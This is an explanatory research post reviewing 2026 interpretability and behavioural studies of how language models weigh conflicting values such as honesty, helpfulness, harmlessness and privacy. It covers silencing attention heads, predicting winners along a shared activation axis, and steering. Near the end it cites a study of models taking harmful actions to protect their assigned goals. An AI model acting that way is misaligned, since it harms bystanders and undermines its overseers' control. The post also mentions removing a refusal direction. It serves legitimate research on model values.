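Researchers have recently studied similar questions about values such as honesty and privacy in language models. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads associated with six qualities. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish, for example, honest answers from dishonest ones. In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3% of heads gave an accuracy above 80% for harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness or coherence.

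To test whether such heads affect behaviour, the researchers almost completely silenced the top 15% for each quality. In Llama 3.1 8B, the honesty score fell from 0.61 to 0.14, compared with 0.41 when they silenced the same number of random heads. The helpfulness score fell from 0.85 to 0.34, compared with 0.77 for random heads.

The results for harmlessness are weaker. On one test, silencing the harmlessness heads lowered the same model's score from 0.48 to 0.22, but silencing random heads also lowered it, to 0.28. On another test, silencing random heads in Llama 3.2 3B did more damage than silencing the harmlessness heads. Also, 15% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B is about 150 heads, which is too many to identify a compact selector.

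Silencing the heads associated with harmlessness, honesty or helpfulness also affected the other two values, because the three groups of heads overlap. In heads associated with both harmlessness and honesty, the directions for the two values were mostly at right angles, and only a few were partly opposed. If the two values competed inside these shared heads, more of the directions should be opposed. Their effects could still oppose each other later, when the model computes its logits.

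Ma and colleagues mostly measured each value separately. A direct test of a tug of war would involve silencing one value on requests where two conflict and measuring whether the other gets stronger.

*Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) studied such conflicts directly, using requests that set ten values against each other in pairs. For example, helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness when a user asks for help knocking down a wasp nest, and with honesty when a user wants a glowing review of a café they have never visited. In many trials, the model also received an instruction to put one value first. Another AI model scored how well each reply preserved each value, and the difference between the scores showed which value the reply favored.

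The researchers then tried to predict the winner from the model's activations. They gave each value *i* a fixed loading λᵢ on a shared axis. If *z* is the position of the model's activations on that axis, the predicted margin between two values is

marginᵢⱼ = (λᵢ − λⱼ) × z

With loadings of 0.5 for privacy and −0.7 for helpfulness, a *z* of 2 predicts that privacy wins by 2.4. A *z* of −2 predicts that helpfulness wins by the same amount. (These values are illustrative, and the study also adjusts the scores for each pair.)

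The best evidence for shared structure is that the method could predict the outcomes of conflicts between pairs of values it had not trained on. Across five models, the average AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. This is the probability that the method correctly ranks two replies, one from each side of the conflict, and 0.5 is chance. When the researchers trained on examples from the pair in question, they could predict the outcome before the model began its reply, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that saw only the text.

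A single axis can therefore carry considerable information about which value will win. This gives some support to the idea that the result can be read in one place, but not to the idea that a selector sits there, because a sum can also be read in one place once the model has computed it, as the final logits can. The method also requires the user to specify which two values are in conflict, so it can't identify the winning value in an unknown situation.

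The shared axis may mostly separate doing what the user wants from protecting something else. Predictions were best for conflicts that involved helpfulness or autonomy and weaker for conflicts between protective values, such as privacy and fairness. Removing a refusal direction left most of the predictive signal intact, so refusal doesn't explain all of this.

Che and Wu also pushed Qwen2.5-7B's activations in opposite directions along the axis. This shifted the margin, which runs from −100 to 100, by an average of 42.8 points across eight pairs. Directions fitted to each pair shifted it by 59.0 points, and random directions by 3.2. Pushing along this axis therefore changes the model's replies, but Che and Wu acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism the model normally uses.

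Che and Wu's formula subtracts one loading from another, so it compares only two values at a time. They chose this form before testing it, and the subtraction doesn't establish that values compete additively. The formula fits equally well with picking the value with the highest score and with summing the support of several values. Che and Wu leave simultaneous conflicts among several values to future work, so their results don't show whether B and C together can override A.

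Other studies measure values only through behaviour. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 12 pairs of opposing values. All ten gave benevolence toward people close at hand higher priority in concrete dilemmas than in a general questionnaire, and eight gave concern for everyone's welfare lower priority in the dilemmas.

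The researchers also asked the models to take a side, for example as a security official or a civil-rights activist discussing surveillance. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value most strongly when arguing for it, less when neutral, and least when arguing against it. Role-play should produce this pattern, so the result is weak evidence of which values guide a model that has no assigned role. Some values were harder to shift than others when the question presented them negatively.

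These shifts fit shard theory, since different contexts could activate different values. They fit the basal ganglia model equally well, since salience also depends on context. A value that resists pressure could have a large weight in a sum, or it could have priority over the others.

### Is suppressing an answer a conflict of values?

A critic could object that most of the circuits compared with the basal ganglia have nothing to do with values. The attention head L10H7 suppresses "love" because the model is about to repeat a word. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to name Michael Batkin's sport because it doesn't recognize the name. But a value should influence decisions in many different situations, including choices between multi-step plans.

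The objection is right about these examples. A model can decline a question because it lacks an answer, without any conflict between honesty and helpfulness. In the café case, however, the model can write a convincing review, and the conflict is over whether it should. Evidence about the first kind of case doesn't necessarily apply to the second.

The best reply is that a language model can act on its values only by producing tokens. An agent that deletes a file or sends a message must first write the command. Whatever settles a conflict between values must therefore affect the logits, and mechanisms that raise or lower logits could carry out the decision. Che and Wu's results strengthen this reply because their interventions changed how whole responses balanced two values, not just which word came first.

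This makes token-level mechanisms relevant to values, but it doesn't show that they settle the conflict. They could be the last step of a decision made in earlier layers. To connect the two levels, researchers would have to follow the same conflict from a single token to a complete action. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) does this for behaviour. It sets an assigned goal against the harm needed to protect that goal, and measures the conflict in settings ranging from a one-token answer to several turns of tool use.

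A model that reasons in writing might write down a reason to go ahead, then notice a privacy problem and revise its plan. Its values would then compete partly through a sequence of written thoughts, somewhat as in Byrnes's model, where a new thought can replace one that seems bad. Measuring the balance among those values at the first token would miss a value that became relevant only halfway through the reasoning.
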